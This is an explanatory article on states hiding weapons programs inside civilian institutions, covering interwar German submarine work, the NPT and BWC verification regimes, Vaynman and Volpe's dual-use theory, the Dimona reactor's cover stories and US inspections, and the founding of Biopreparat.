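# Weapons programs hidden inside civilian institutions, from Dimona to commercial AI

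## What it means to hide a weapons program in a civilian institution

Civilian cover means placing weapons work inside an institution that does, or appears to do, civilian work. Governments have used reactors, vaccine institutes, factories and trading firms this way, usually to make something that a treaty banned or a rival would have tried to stop. A cover story is the false or partial account a government gives of such a place.

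An early example is Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (I.v.S.), a Dutch design firm that German shipbuilders set up in 1922 with the German navy's approval. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles had barred Germany from building or acquiring any submarine, even for commercial use. The steel and arms maker Krupp owned one of the shipyards involved and kept its connection with the firm secret. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947), the court record from the trial of Krupp's managers, quotes a company memorandum that describes the purpose of I.v.S. as "the preservation and further implementation of German U-boat experiences."

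Turkey bought two submarines from the firm before 1927, and yards in Spain and Finland built others to its designs. Hitler's government renounced the treaty's military limits on 16 March 1935. The navy put a new submarine into service on 29 June and had twelve, with trained crews, by 1 October. In its own secret history, the navy credited the work abroad. It had every reason to flatter itself there, but it could not have gone from nothing to twelve submarines in six and a half months.

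### Four arrangements

"Hidden in a civilian institution" can describe four different arrangements, and Germany between the wars had some version of each.

- A military site under a false label. The civilian purpose is mostly or wholly fiction. An outline of the German navy's history, in the collection of the Nuremberg Trials Project, lists a submarine school that the navy formed in disguise in 1932. Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona is a famous later case.
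- A secret unit inside a working civilian body. Real products leave by the front gate while part of the staff does something else. From 1922 Krupp's artillery designers worked with army officers on guns that the firm had no license to make, at a company that was also turning out locomotives and milk cans. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat did the same with drugs and vaccines on a far larger scale.
- A front company, meaning a firm whose ordinary business hides work or purchases for a state weapons program. I.v.S. was one. Its Turkish customers received real submarines.
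- An open civilian program kept as a weapons option. Here the label is true. The program gives the state a latent capability, which is civilian technology and skill that would let it build a weapon quickly, and a state that keeps one on purpose without deciding to build is hedging.

Krupp came close to this last arrangement too. After 1919 it made padlocks, cash registers and trash carts, some at a loss, to keep its gunmakers together and in practice. The padlocks were real products, but Gustav Krupp boasted in 1941 that even the Allied inspectors "were duped".

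An outsider's chances of detecting a weapons program depend a good deal on the arrangement. A visitor who gets inside a falsely labeled military site may see at once that nobody there does the advertised work. In a working vaccine institute, the visitor sees real scientists and real vaccine, and has to notice that something else is going on as well. A front company's paperwork can be accurate in every line and mislead only about who the customer is. An open program may conceal nothing, and outsiders want to know what the government intends, which no inspection can settle. Real programs also mix these arrangements, as Krupp did.

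### Why a state hides weapons work this way

Weapons programs need buildings, specialists, imported equipment and a reason to keep strangers out, and a civilian institution has all four. For the German navy, the specialists mattered most. According to its secret history, foreign orders would keep a German submarine office "in constant practice and on top of technical developments". Imports matter more when the equipment is hard to make at home. A vaccine plant can order fermenters from abroad without having to justify the purchase, but the same order from an army laboratory raises questions. Companies also routinely guard trade secrets, so a locked door in a factory looks ordinary.

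Concealment is also inconvenient, but states accept it because exposure would be worse. Captain Schuessler (1937), in *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919-1935*, described the need for camouflage as the only thing still hampering the navy's commander between 1933 and 1935.

Sanctions are the mildest penalty for being caught, and they can reach individual scientists. In July 2026, Britain imposed them on seven Russian researchers and two laboratories over chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). A rival may also attack before the weapon is ready. West German officials considered this risk in 1967, according to diplomatic records cited in *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. The officials disliked the idea of Soviet-backed inspectors in their nuclear plants, but saw that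 inspections would show Moscow that Bonn was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

In 1927, the German cabinet feared that proof of a treaty breach would come out. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a declassified history, describes how close I.v.S., the Dutch bureau, came to exposure. Captain Walther Lohmann ran the navy's secret funds, initially at least $25 million, and used some of the money to subsidize the bureau, which dealt with navy headquarters through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. He also put more than $2.5 million into a failing film company. One of the company's former directors, who had resigned in disgust, talked to a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*.

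The articles that followed in August 1927 caused a sensation, but the journalist thought the affair was an attempt to strengthen the political right and knew nothing of the submarines. The cabinet pressured the newspaper and quietly retired Lohmann, partly because a court-martial might have exposed the treaty violations. One Communist deputy, Ernst Schneller, correctly told parliament that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping, in preparation for a joint assault on the Soviet Union, and the serious German press ignored the whole speech.

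The foreign press missed the treaty breach as well. The CIA history suggests that London and Paris preferred not to notice, but this is a guess made without access to British or French diplomatic reports. The secret work continued after the scandal, and spending on illegal projects rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. A supervisory commission was now in place to prevent another venture like the film company.

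### What the treaties forbid

The Treaty of Versailles banned German submarines whatever their purpose. A single hull in a German yard would have proved a violation, so the hulls were built in Spain and Finland. The two treaties that matter most for the later cases allow most of the equipment but forbid using it for weapons.

The first of these is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Under the 1968 treaty, only a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable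 right" to peaceful nuclear energy and provides for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how among members.

The treaty lets a member enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two ways of getting the explosive material for a bomb, so long as the IAEA can check the purpose. The same plant can make reactor fuel, which is legal, or bomb material for a weapons program, which is not. American officials saw early that the two uses were hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1963 intelligence estimate that called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". They also quote an official who wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear facility on their own, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection".

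The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) depends even more on purpose. Article I, as given in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, bans members from ever developing, producing or keeping germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective ends. It also bans them from having weapons or delivery equipment designed to use such agents. But a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Biological Weapons Convention* likewise describes the ban as "not absolute". It adds that few pieces of equipment could be shown from their design to have no use except as a weapon. An inspector therefore learns very little from seeing a fermenter. The useful evidence is what the staff grow in it, how much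 they grow, and where the product goes.

The BWC has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page lists 189 member states. A member that suspects another may complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. In 1994 the members set up a group to draft a binding agreement to strengthen the convention. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General told them in December 2026 that there was still no way to verify compliance. Article X of the convention grants the same kind of right to trade in equipment as the NPT does. A civilian label therefore gives a program access to foreign suppliers under both treaties, but it brings inspectors only under the NPT.

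### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 article offers a general explanation of why states would accept inspectors in their reactors but not in their biology laboratories. Nearly all technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, so they argue that calling something dual-use explains little. They attribute the difference to two properties of the technology.

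Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The two scholars judge it by whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development path and deployment, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, other states need to see more before they can trust an agreement.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more harm an inspection does. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it is not building them. They will also learn about the country's wartime production base, and perhaps about the power systems that give its commercial drones an edge. A visit to a nuclear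 plant reveals far less, because nuclear technology is largely separate from the rest of the military and the economy.

Together, the two give four combinations, and Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies into them. Some technologies changed over time and are counted more than once, for a total of 29 episodes.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 episodes: space technology before 1970, long-range rockets after 1970 | Inspections give away too much, but states can mostly watch from outside. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and submarines |
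| Hard to distinguish | States need intrusive inspections and can usually live with them. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone", where agreements fail. 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology after 1970, biotechnology after 1953 |

The best evidence comes from technologies whose civilian and military versions became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. The Americans dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides signed limits. Other scholars credit better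 spy satellites. In response, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to the rockets themselves. This is fair evidence that the rockets had changed, but it does not show that the satellites were unimportant.

Space weapons became harder to distinguish from civilian technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections, because American officials thought they could tell a weapon from a scientific satellite. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had spread through both the armed forces and commerce. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to try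 would reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe score 23 of their 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This result is suspiciously clean, and the evidence for the dead zone is weaker than the total suggests. For motor vehicles, the data set lists no agreement and, unlike the entries for drones, cyber weapons and space, gives no sign that anyone considered one. Biotechnology is the exception in the dead zone because it has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe still count it as partial support because the convention cannot be verified.

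Chemical and modern biological technology also get identical scores. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is little used by armed forces but widely used in the economy. Yet the article puts chemistry in the group where inspections should work and biology in the dead zone. It places chemistry there because the weapons had only a niche military role, but it describes biological weapons in the same terms. The theory ought to explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one doesn't, but that difference seems to depend on something outside the two scores.

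Vaynman and Volpe qualify their argument with "all else being equal" and deny that technology has a "determinative effect", since rivalry, domestic politics and the balance of power also matter. They set out to explain which agreements states can reach, not whether a given state will cheat or get caught. Submarines, for example, score as easy to distinguish, but Germany still maintained a forbidden submarine capability through I.v.S. for thirteen years, because it had to hide only drawings and trained people. The data set covers finished weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and leaves out components, manufacturing methods and technologies that merely improve other weapons.

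Artificial intelligence is not among the 24 technologies either. The article's conclusion predicts that AI will fall in the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be everywhere. It suggests that states try to limit what others do with AI instead of what they possess. But it also describes AI as an "enabling technology" for many other capabilities, and the article's own rules excluded enabling technologies from the data.

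## The Dimona reactor and its changing cover stories

During the 1960s, American scientists repeatedly visited Israel's nuclear complex near the town of Dimona, in the Negev desert, and reached the wrong conclusion about it. The complex could produce plutonium for a bomb. Its reactor ran on natural uranium and turned a little of it into plutonium, and a separation plant, also called a reprocessing plant, dissolved the used fuel and extracted the plutonium. Israel gave several false accounts of the reactor until the United States identified it in 1960. Israel then admitted to the reactor, said that it was for peaceful research, and hid the separation plant.

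### A French reactor and Norwegian heavy water

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion started the project in 1955. He gave it to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the Defense Ministry, who wanted a foreign supplier to provide as complete a package as possible. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, covers the search for a supplier.

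Israel first approached the United States. In July 1956 Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, asked for help with a 10-megawatt reactor and its heavy water, a form of water that lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. The Americans replied that a reactor with "plutonium production capabilities" would need stricter safeguards, and Israel dropped the request.

In September 1956 the French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor. Then Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis, and the Soviet Union responded with nuclear threats. France, already working toward its own bomb, agreed to help Israel get one. In October 1957 Peres signed a deal for a much larger reactor, comparable to the one that made plutonium at Marcoule in southern France.

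Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which reprints a later collection by Cohen and Burr, describes a separate contract between Israel and the French company Saint-Gobain for the separation plant. The company kept working after President de Gaulle ended his government's official part in the project in 1960.

Norway supplied 20 tons of heavy water for the reactor under an agreement of February 1959. Gunnar Randers, who ran Norway's atomic energy institute, had written privately in 1957 that Israel wanted it for a 40-megawatt "production reactor". The seller was Noratom, a company set up to promote Norway's nuclear industry. It bought back heavy water it had sold to Britain and had it shipped directly from there to Israel. Norway's Foreign Ministry insisted on a promise of peaceful use and a right to inspect. According to the reference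 site Nuclear Weapon Archive, Norway was able to use that right once, in April 1961, before the heavy water had gone into the reactor.

Israel accepted a much smaller reactor from the United States under Atoms for Peace, the American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The reactor was at Nahal Soreq, south of Tel Aviv. The American government paid $350,000 of the $800,000 price, according to the JTA news agency's report *Israel to Start Operating Atomic Reactor This Year; Aided by U.S*. Journalists toured the building before it opened, and the reactor started up in June 1960.

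Cohen and Burr call Soreq the "camouflage" for Dimona. Anyone who heard about an Israeli reactor could assume it was Soreq. CIA director Allen Dulles complained to President Eisenhower in December 1960 that Israel was deliberately confusing the two reactors.

### The textile plant and its successors

The best-known story about Dimona is that Israel passed the reactor off as a textile factory. Addy Cohen, who handled foreign aid at the Israeli Treasury, did so in September 1960, though he says nobody planned it. He was showing the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, some development projects by helicopter when someone in the party asked about a large construction site. "Why, that's a textile plant," Cohen replied.

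In 2015, at 87, he told the editors of the document collection that the question had caught him unprepared. He had thought of an architect in his wife's family who had designed a real textile plant at Dimona, and based his story on that.

The documents from 1960 fit this account less well. When American diplomats asked him that December why he had said it, he answered "that was our story at the time", which sounds as if other officials used the story too. According to the embassy's telegram about these conversations, he also told it on a flight in February 1960, seven months before the flight on which he supposedly improvised it. He may have made it up on one trip and repeated it on another, but the claim that he improvised it rests on his memory fifty-five years later.

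The textile plant was also only one of many explanations. The documents that Cohen and Burr published record at least these:

| When | Who gave the explanation | What the site was supposed to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Addy Cohen, to American officials in a helicopter | A textile plant |
| 1960, exact dates unknown | Addy Cohen and other liaison officials, to American diplomats | Metallurgical research, a weather station, part of a "new university" |
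| Autumn 1960 | Israeli hosts, to a visiting American professor | An agricultural experiment station |
| November 1960 | Bergmann, to the same professor | A power reactor, to be announced soon |
| December 1960 | Israel's ambassador in Washington and Ben-Gurion | A peaceful research reactor |

One Israeli official, Eliezer Preminger of the Ministry of Development, came closer to the truth. He described the place to the head of the American aid mission as a "military installation" and referred him to the embassy's military attaché. If the embassy had compared all these answers, it would have known that something was wrong. Murat Williams, its former deputy chief, did not catalog them until January 1961, when the secret was already out.

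Ben-Gurion told parliament on 21 December that Dimona was a research reactor that would serve industry, agriculture, health and science. Three days later he told Reid that the Negev badly needed electricity, but when Reid asked whether the reactor would produce any, he said no, it was for research and training. He attributed the secrecy to the Arab boycott, saying that foreign suppliers did not want their names known. This was by far the best of his explanations, because the boycott was real and Israeli officials could cite it whenever a visitor wanted a photograph or a supplier's name.

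### How the Americans found out

In late July 1960, an employee of American Machine and Foundry, the company that built Soreq, told the U.S. embassy in Tel Aviv that French workers were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. This is the first known American report of Dimona.

Washington did not send the embassies detailed questions until 19 October, and marked them routine. In Paris, a French atomic energy official "stated flatly" that his commission was not helping Israel to build a power reactor. This was literally true, because Dimona was not a power reactor. Cohen and Burr say he may have been unaware of the project, which few of his colleagues knew about. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* treats his answer as deliberately misleading.

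American and British military attachés photographed the site. Their pictures from the last months of 1960 plainly show a reactor dome, contradicting the cover story that the site was a textile plant.

The professor in the table was Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan who was advising Israel on training. At the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, he noticed that Israel was preparing to train far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. At the Weizmann Institute, his guide was distressed when someone mentioned that one unit expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. On 1 December he described his findings to officials in Washington, and he judged that the reactor could produce plutonium for weapons.

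A week later, on 8 December, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate. The analysts said the complex might be for research or electricity, but concluded that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose of this effort." They expected Israel to have some weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, and possibly as early as 1962. They treated the secrecy and the remote location as strong evidence, but a country under boycott might also hide a research reactor. The reactor's size and type were better evidence. Secretary of State Christian Herter told a French diplomat that it was at least ten times as large as Israel claimed and seemed designed to make plutonium.

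Six days before the estimate, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together the agencies' nuclear specialists, produced a more definite report. It stated that the project included a "plutonium separation plant", and it is the only known American report from the period to state this without qualification. Burr and Cohen (2024) announced its release in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*.

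The committee gave no source for its finding. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call it a mystery that the finding disappeared from later estimates, and suggest that very few people may have known of it. On 19 December John McCone, chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told Eisenhower that his people also believed there was a separation plant. He added that it would make no sense for Israel to do only "part of the job". That remark was an inference, and the committee may have had little more to go on. If so, its finding would have been easy to drop once American visitors reported seeing no such plant.

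### Clues in the files

On 13 December 1960, Eisenhower's intelligence chiefs ordered a post-mortem on why they had found out about Dimona so late. The report went to the new president, John F. Kennedy, at the end of January. The investigators found that some agencies had held useful information since April 1958.

The earliest clue came from Bergmann. In March 1958 the State Department told the Tel Aviv embassy that it had an "urgent" need for information on Israel's nuclear work, citing a newspaper report that France was supplying uranium. When an embassy official asked Bergmann about this on 15 April, he denied the uranium story and said that France and Israel exchanged only information. But he also mentioned plans for an "experimental nuclear reactor" within two or two and a half years. The Americans took this to mean Soreq, where construction had begun that January. A clerk then filed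 the embassy's report under research and development instead of nuclear energy, where someone would have looked for it.

The heavy water sale was a second missed chance. On 5 June 1959 Norway's Foreign Ministry told a visiting AEC official about the sale, without saying how large it was. Richard Kerry, a diplomat at the Oslo embassy, sent a memo on the conversation to Washington ten days later, but it went no higher than the middle ranks of the State Department and the AEC. The CIA learned of the sale separately in 1960, and its officers did not see the memo until that December.

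Also in mid-1959, a secret source reported a site in the Negev. Analysts discounted the report because other claims in it were "demonstrably untrue", according to the post-mortem quoted in *Dimona Revealed*. Discounting a bad source was reasonable, but in this case it was a mistake.

According to its published abstract, the U.S. Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) attributed the delay in understanding Israel's intentions to poor communication and poor analysis. It judged that the agencies could have understood them at least a year sooner from information they already had.

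Some in American intelligence believed the failure was deliberate. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photo analyst, recalled that U-2 spy planes photographed the digging near Beersheba in 1958 and that his center judged it a "probable" nuclear site. His superior, Arthur Lundahl, showed the pictures to Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, then head of the AEC. Neither man reacted, and afterward Brugioni and Lundahl thought Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb. John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1964 to 1968, suspected that officials sympathetic to Israel had held back reports.

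The public version of the post-mortem does not mention the U-2 flights, so it cannot refute Brugioni. But he and Lundahl were guessing what the president wanted from his silence, and he may have had little to say about a photograph of an excavation. The State Department was also urgently asking for information in that same spring of 1958, which would be odd if the government had decided not to know. Surviving records from December 1960 show that senior officials were surprised and angry in private. One wrote of a widespread impression that "the Israelis have inexcusably duped us".

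Poor information sharing therefore explains most of the delay, although a few people at the top may have known more than they passed on. JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor Is Kept No Secret* quoted Israeli sources at the time as saying that nobody had known about the reactor because "no Government had asked about it". This was false, since an American diplomat had asked Bergmann about French nuclear help in 1958, and the party in the helicopter had asked Addy Cohen what the building was.

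### What the American visitors saw

Kennedy refused to meet Ben-Gurion until American scientists had seen the reactor. Two men from the AEC spent part of Saturday 20 May 1961 at Dimona, and they described the trip in *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* (1961). It was a holiday, so they met only director Manes Pratt, a few senior staff and the guards. Pratt's people answered every question but allowed no photographs and handed over no documents.

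Pratt told them that Israel was building a 26-megawatt research reactor to gain experience for future nuclear power. He said the site would also include a pilot plant for separating plutonium, able to handle one kilogram of used fuel a day, because Israel might someday want plutonium as reactor fuel. Admitting to the pilot plant gave Israel an innocent reason to employ separation chemists and buy their equipment, while Israel kept the full-scale plant secret.

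The visitors noted that with some changes the reactor might run at about twice its stated power and so produce more plutonium. They called such a conservative design "understandable for a project of this type". On their return, they told the State Department they were satisfied that Israel had concealed nothing.

Kennedy met Ben-Gurion ten days after the visit. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* compares the American and Israeli records of the conversation. Ben-Gurion said that Dimona's purposes were peaceful "for the time being", and the American note-taker complained that he spoke fast and in a low voice. Neither he nor the scientists persuaded American intelligence analysts, who wrote in the CIA's *The Outlook for Israel* in October 1961 that Israel "may have decided to undertake a nuclear weapons program."

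The second visit to Dimona, in September 1962, came after months of American requests and lasted about 45 minutes. Two AEC scientists who had been inspecting Soreq were returning from a trip to the Dead Sea when their host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, suggested stopping at the reactor. Ne'eman later described the outing as a trick to relieve the pressure for a proper inspection.

Kennedy pushed hard for regular inspections in 1963, and Levi Eshkol, who had succeeded Ben-Gurion that June, agreed to "periodic visits". That September Eshkol told senior cabinet colleagues he feared the Americans would find the separation plant, then under construction.

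The first team under the new arrangement came in January 1964, and its report shows how a careful visitor could reach the wrong conclusions. The U.S. Inspection Team's *Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964) describes more than eleven hours on the site, ending after dark with flashlights in a building that had no electricity. Several dozen staff had come in on a Saturday to help. Pratt would not give the visitors a copy of the site map, but nobody objected when one of them began to draw it, and one of the hosts laughed and pointed out that north was wrong on the map. The visit also had its own cover story, and Israeli scientists who met the Americans at dinner thought they were an ordinary scientific delegation.

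This team saw several mismatches, meaning features that the declared civilian purpose did not explain:

- Planned and existing equipment would let Israel make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a year, five or six times what the reactor needed. The Israelis said that they had bought the smallest furnace on the market and wanted to be self-sufficient.
- A chemical engineer gave figures implying that Israel might already have some 15 tons of its own uranium. This seemed to agitate Pratt, who joined in the questioning until the engineer settled on about three.
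- Pratt said that rising costs and a French gift of 150 grams of plutonium had led Israel to postpone the pilot separation plant indefinitely. The concrete cell for it was there, behind steel doors, full of crates. But in another building, work on separation equipment was continuing, and the Israeli in charge seemed surprised to hear that the plant was off.

The team recorded all of this and accepted the explanations. It assumed, for example, that few of the staff knew yet about the decision to postpone the pilot plant. The team did not enter about ten warehouses and garages, the laundry, the medical center or the service building. It still believed it had seen every significant facility, and concluded that Israel would need two or three years to build a bomb once it decided to.

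American officials asked for better terms for the next visit: two full days, access to the reactor's operating records, independent measurements of what it had produced, and the right to check where any plutonium was. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) compares these terms to those the IAEA later made standard. Eshkol refused them all. He told the ambassador that the Americans would come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'".

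In January 1965 the team had ten hours at Dimona. Pratt said that Israel had approved neither a research program nor a budget for the coming year, and the visitors found work suspended in several buildings. They took Dimona for a struggling civilian center and saw "no near-term possibility" of a weapons program. The Israelis declined to discuss uranium purchases abroad, although American intelligence knew that Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina.

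Israel finished the separation plant that year and was producing weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. The plant had six stories, all underground. Dimona's staff spent weeks before each visit disguising the site. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1991 that they had built a false control room to show visitors misleading readings, but his sources for this were anonymous.

The 1966 team considered whether Israel was deceiving it. It allowed a "bare possibility" that the reactor had produced about three kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, and it advised American intelligence to watch the whole country for a hidden plant.

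In February 1967 several Israelis told the American embassy that the separation plant was at Dimona, that it was finished or nearly so, and that Israel could assemble a bomb in six to eight weeks. Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, doubted the timing but asked in a memo for the next inspection team to look into the claims. The team went in late April and reported that no separation plant was "in existence or under construction". Cohen and Burr do not know whether the inspectors had seen the memo. About a month after the inspection, as war with its Arab neighbors approached, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

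The visits ended in 1969. Cohen and Burr count eight in one article and nine in another, perhaps because one count leaves out the 1962 stop, which lasted only 45 minutes.

American unwillingness to know about Dimona is easier to find in these years than in the 1950s. Lyndon Johnson's government had identified the right terms for an inspection and had considerable leverage over Israel, but it gave way when Eshkol refused. Johnson had other business with Israel, and reassuring reports were useful to him. American officials wanted to tell Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful, so that he would not start a nuclear program or attack.

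But the scientists seem to have been honestly mistaken. They and the intelligence agencies assumed that Israel had no separation plant and would need a new political decision to build one, which the Americans expected to notice. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, was one of the few who disagreed. He was sure that Israel wanted weapons and hinted that it was running a deception, but he did not know about the plant either.

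In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that the United States would tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel kept quiet about it. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes a 1974 American intelligence estimate: "we believe that Israel already has produced nuclear weapons".

### Mordechai Vanunu

The public got its proof from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona who had secretly photographed the inside of the underground plant. In 1986 he took the photographs to the *Sunday Times* in London, which had a nuclear physicist, Frank Barnaby, question him in detail about the work. The newspaper ran the story on its front page on 5 October. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped Vanunu. They took him to Israel, where a court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

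French sources soon supported Vanunu's account. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy from 1951 to 1970, told the *Sunday Times* that Dimona had been a complete weapons complex from the start, with a separation plant in the original design. Perrin had been in office when France made the deal, so his account did not depend on Vanunu's.

The French journalist Pierre Péan had already described the plant publicly in 1982, using French sources. Vanunu added an employee's testimony, with photographs, that the plant existed and was making plutonium for bombs. Together with Perrin's statement, his testimony showed that Israel had decided to build a separation plant before it broke ground at Dimona, and that American intelligence agencies had been wrong to assume for years that the decision was still to come.

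Mordechai Vanunu's production figures are less certain than the plant's existence. The *Sunday Times* used them to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons. In 1999 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency put the number at 60 to 80.

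## How the Soviet Union built a weapons program inside Biopreparat

Biopreparat was a Soviet state organization that developed biological weapons inside the drug, vaccine and pesticide institutes and factories it ran. Israel gave poor explanations for its single desert complex at Dimona, but the Soviet Union had about forty sites and could support its cover story with real medicines and pesticides. The Soviet program ran for more than fifteen years before a senior insider, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

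### A secret decision and a public decree

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the work had stalled. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later helped to found Biopreparat, claimed that the military command had considered ending it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, suggests that the work stalled because the generals had more faith in nuclear weapons and because Soviet biology had not recovered after the agronomist Trofim Lysenko persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics.

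The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up with the West in genetic engineering. He was well placed to ask for money because he advised both the Politburo and the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to urge a large weapons program based on the new biology. He supposedly modeled the memorandum on one that a physicist had sent Stalin in 1938 about nuclear weapons. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum but heard the gist from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

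Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research. If they are right, Ovchinnikov, who did more than anyone to get the program started, mainly wanted money for Soviet biology.

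According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the U.S. Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the weapons program at the very end of 1971. On 10 April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The original British draft of the treaty banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

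The United States may have made the decision easier. The FBI and the U.S. Army were running an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American program was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this in 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet decision.

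Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it made no difference. The former Soviet officials and scientists he interviewed gave him no reason to think otherwise, and Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it. The papers are weak evidence because the earliest dates from some fifteen years after the decision, so the interviews count for more.

A public decree followed in 1974, in which the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers (the Soviet cabinet) ordered measures to speed up work in molecular biology and genetics and apply the results in the economy. A 1986 editorial in a Soviet journal, *Задачи и роль физико-химической биологии и биотехнологии в ускорении научно-технического прогресса* ("The tasks and role of physicochemical biology and biotechnology in accelerating scientific and technical progress"), cites the decree by title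 and credits it with a decisive role in Soviet biotechnology. It reports results that include human interferon, and describes insulin and growth hormone as nearly ready.

The editorial does not mention weapons, but the decree gave Biopreparat a public reason to exist. Once the government had announced that it wanted more molecular biology, a new microbiology institute outside Moscow or Novosibirsk needed no special explanation.

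The civilian and secret programs may also have shared their later decrees. The editorial lists two more decrees on biotechnology, from 1981 and 1985. Zilinskas quotes a recent director of Ovchinnikov's old institute as saying that the country's "biosecurity" work went ahead under three joint decrees, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. Either the same decrees covered both kinds of work in 1981 and 1985, or the government issued a secret decree alongside each public one.

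Accounts of Biopreparat's founding differ by about a year. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) dates it to a secret decree that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev issued in 1973. The book is the memoir of Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, an army doctor who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief and left for the United States in 1992. But the order that formally set up the organization is dated 24 April 1974. The leadership probably made the decision in 1973, and the civilian administration carried it out the next spring.

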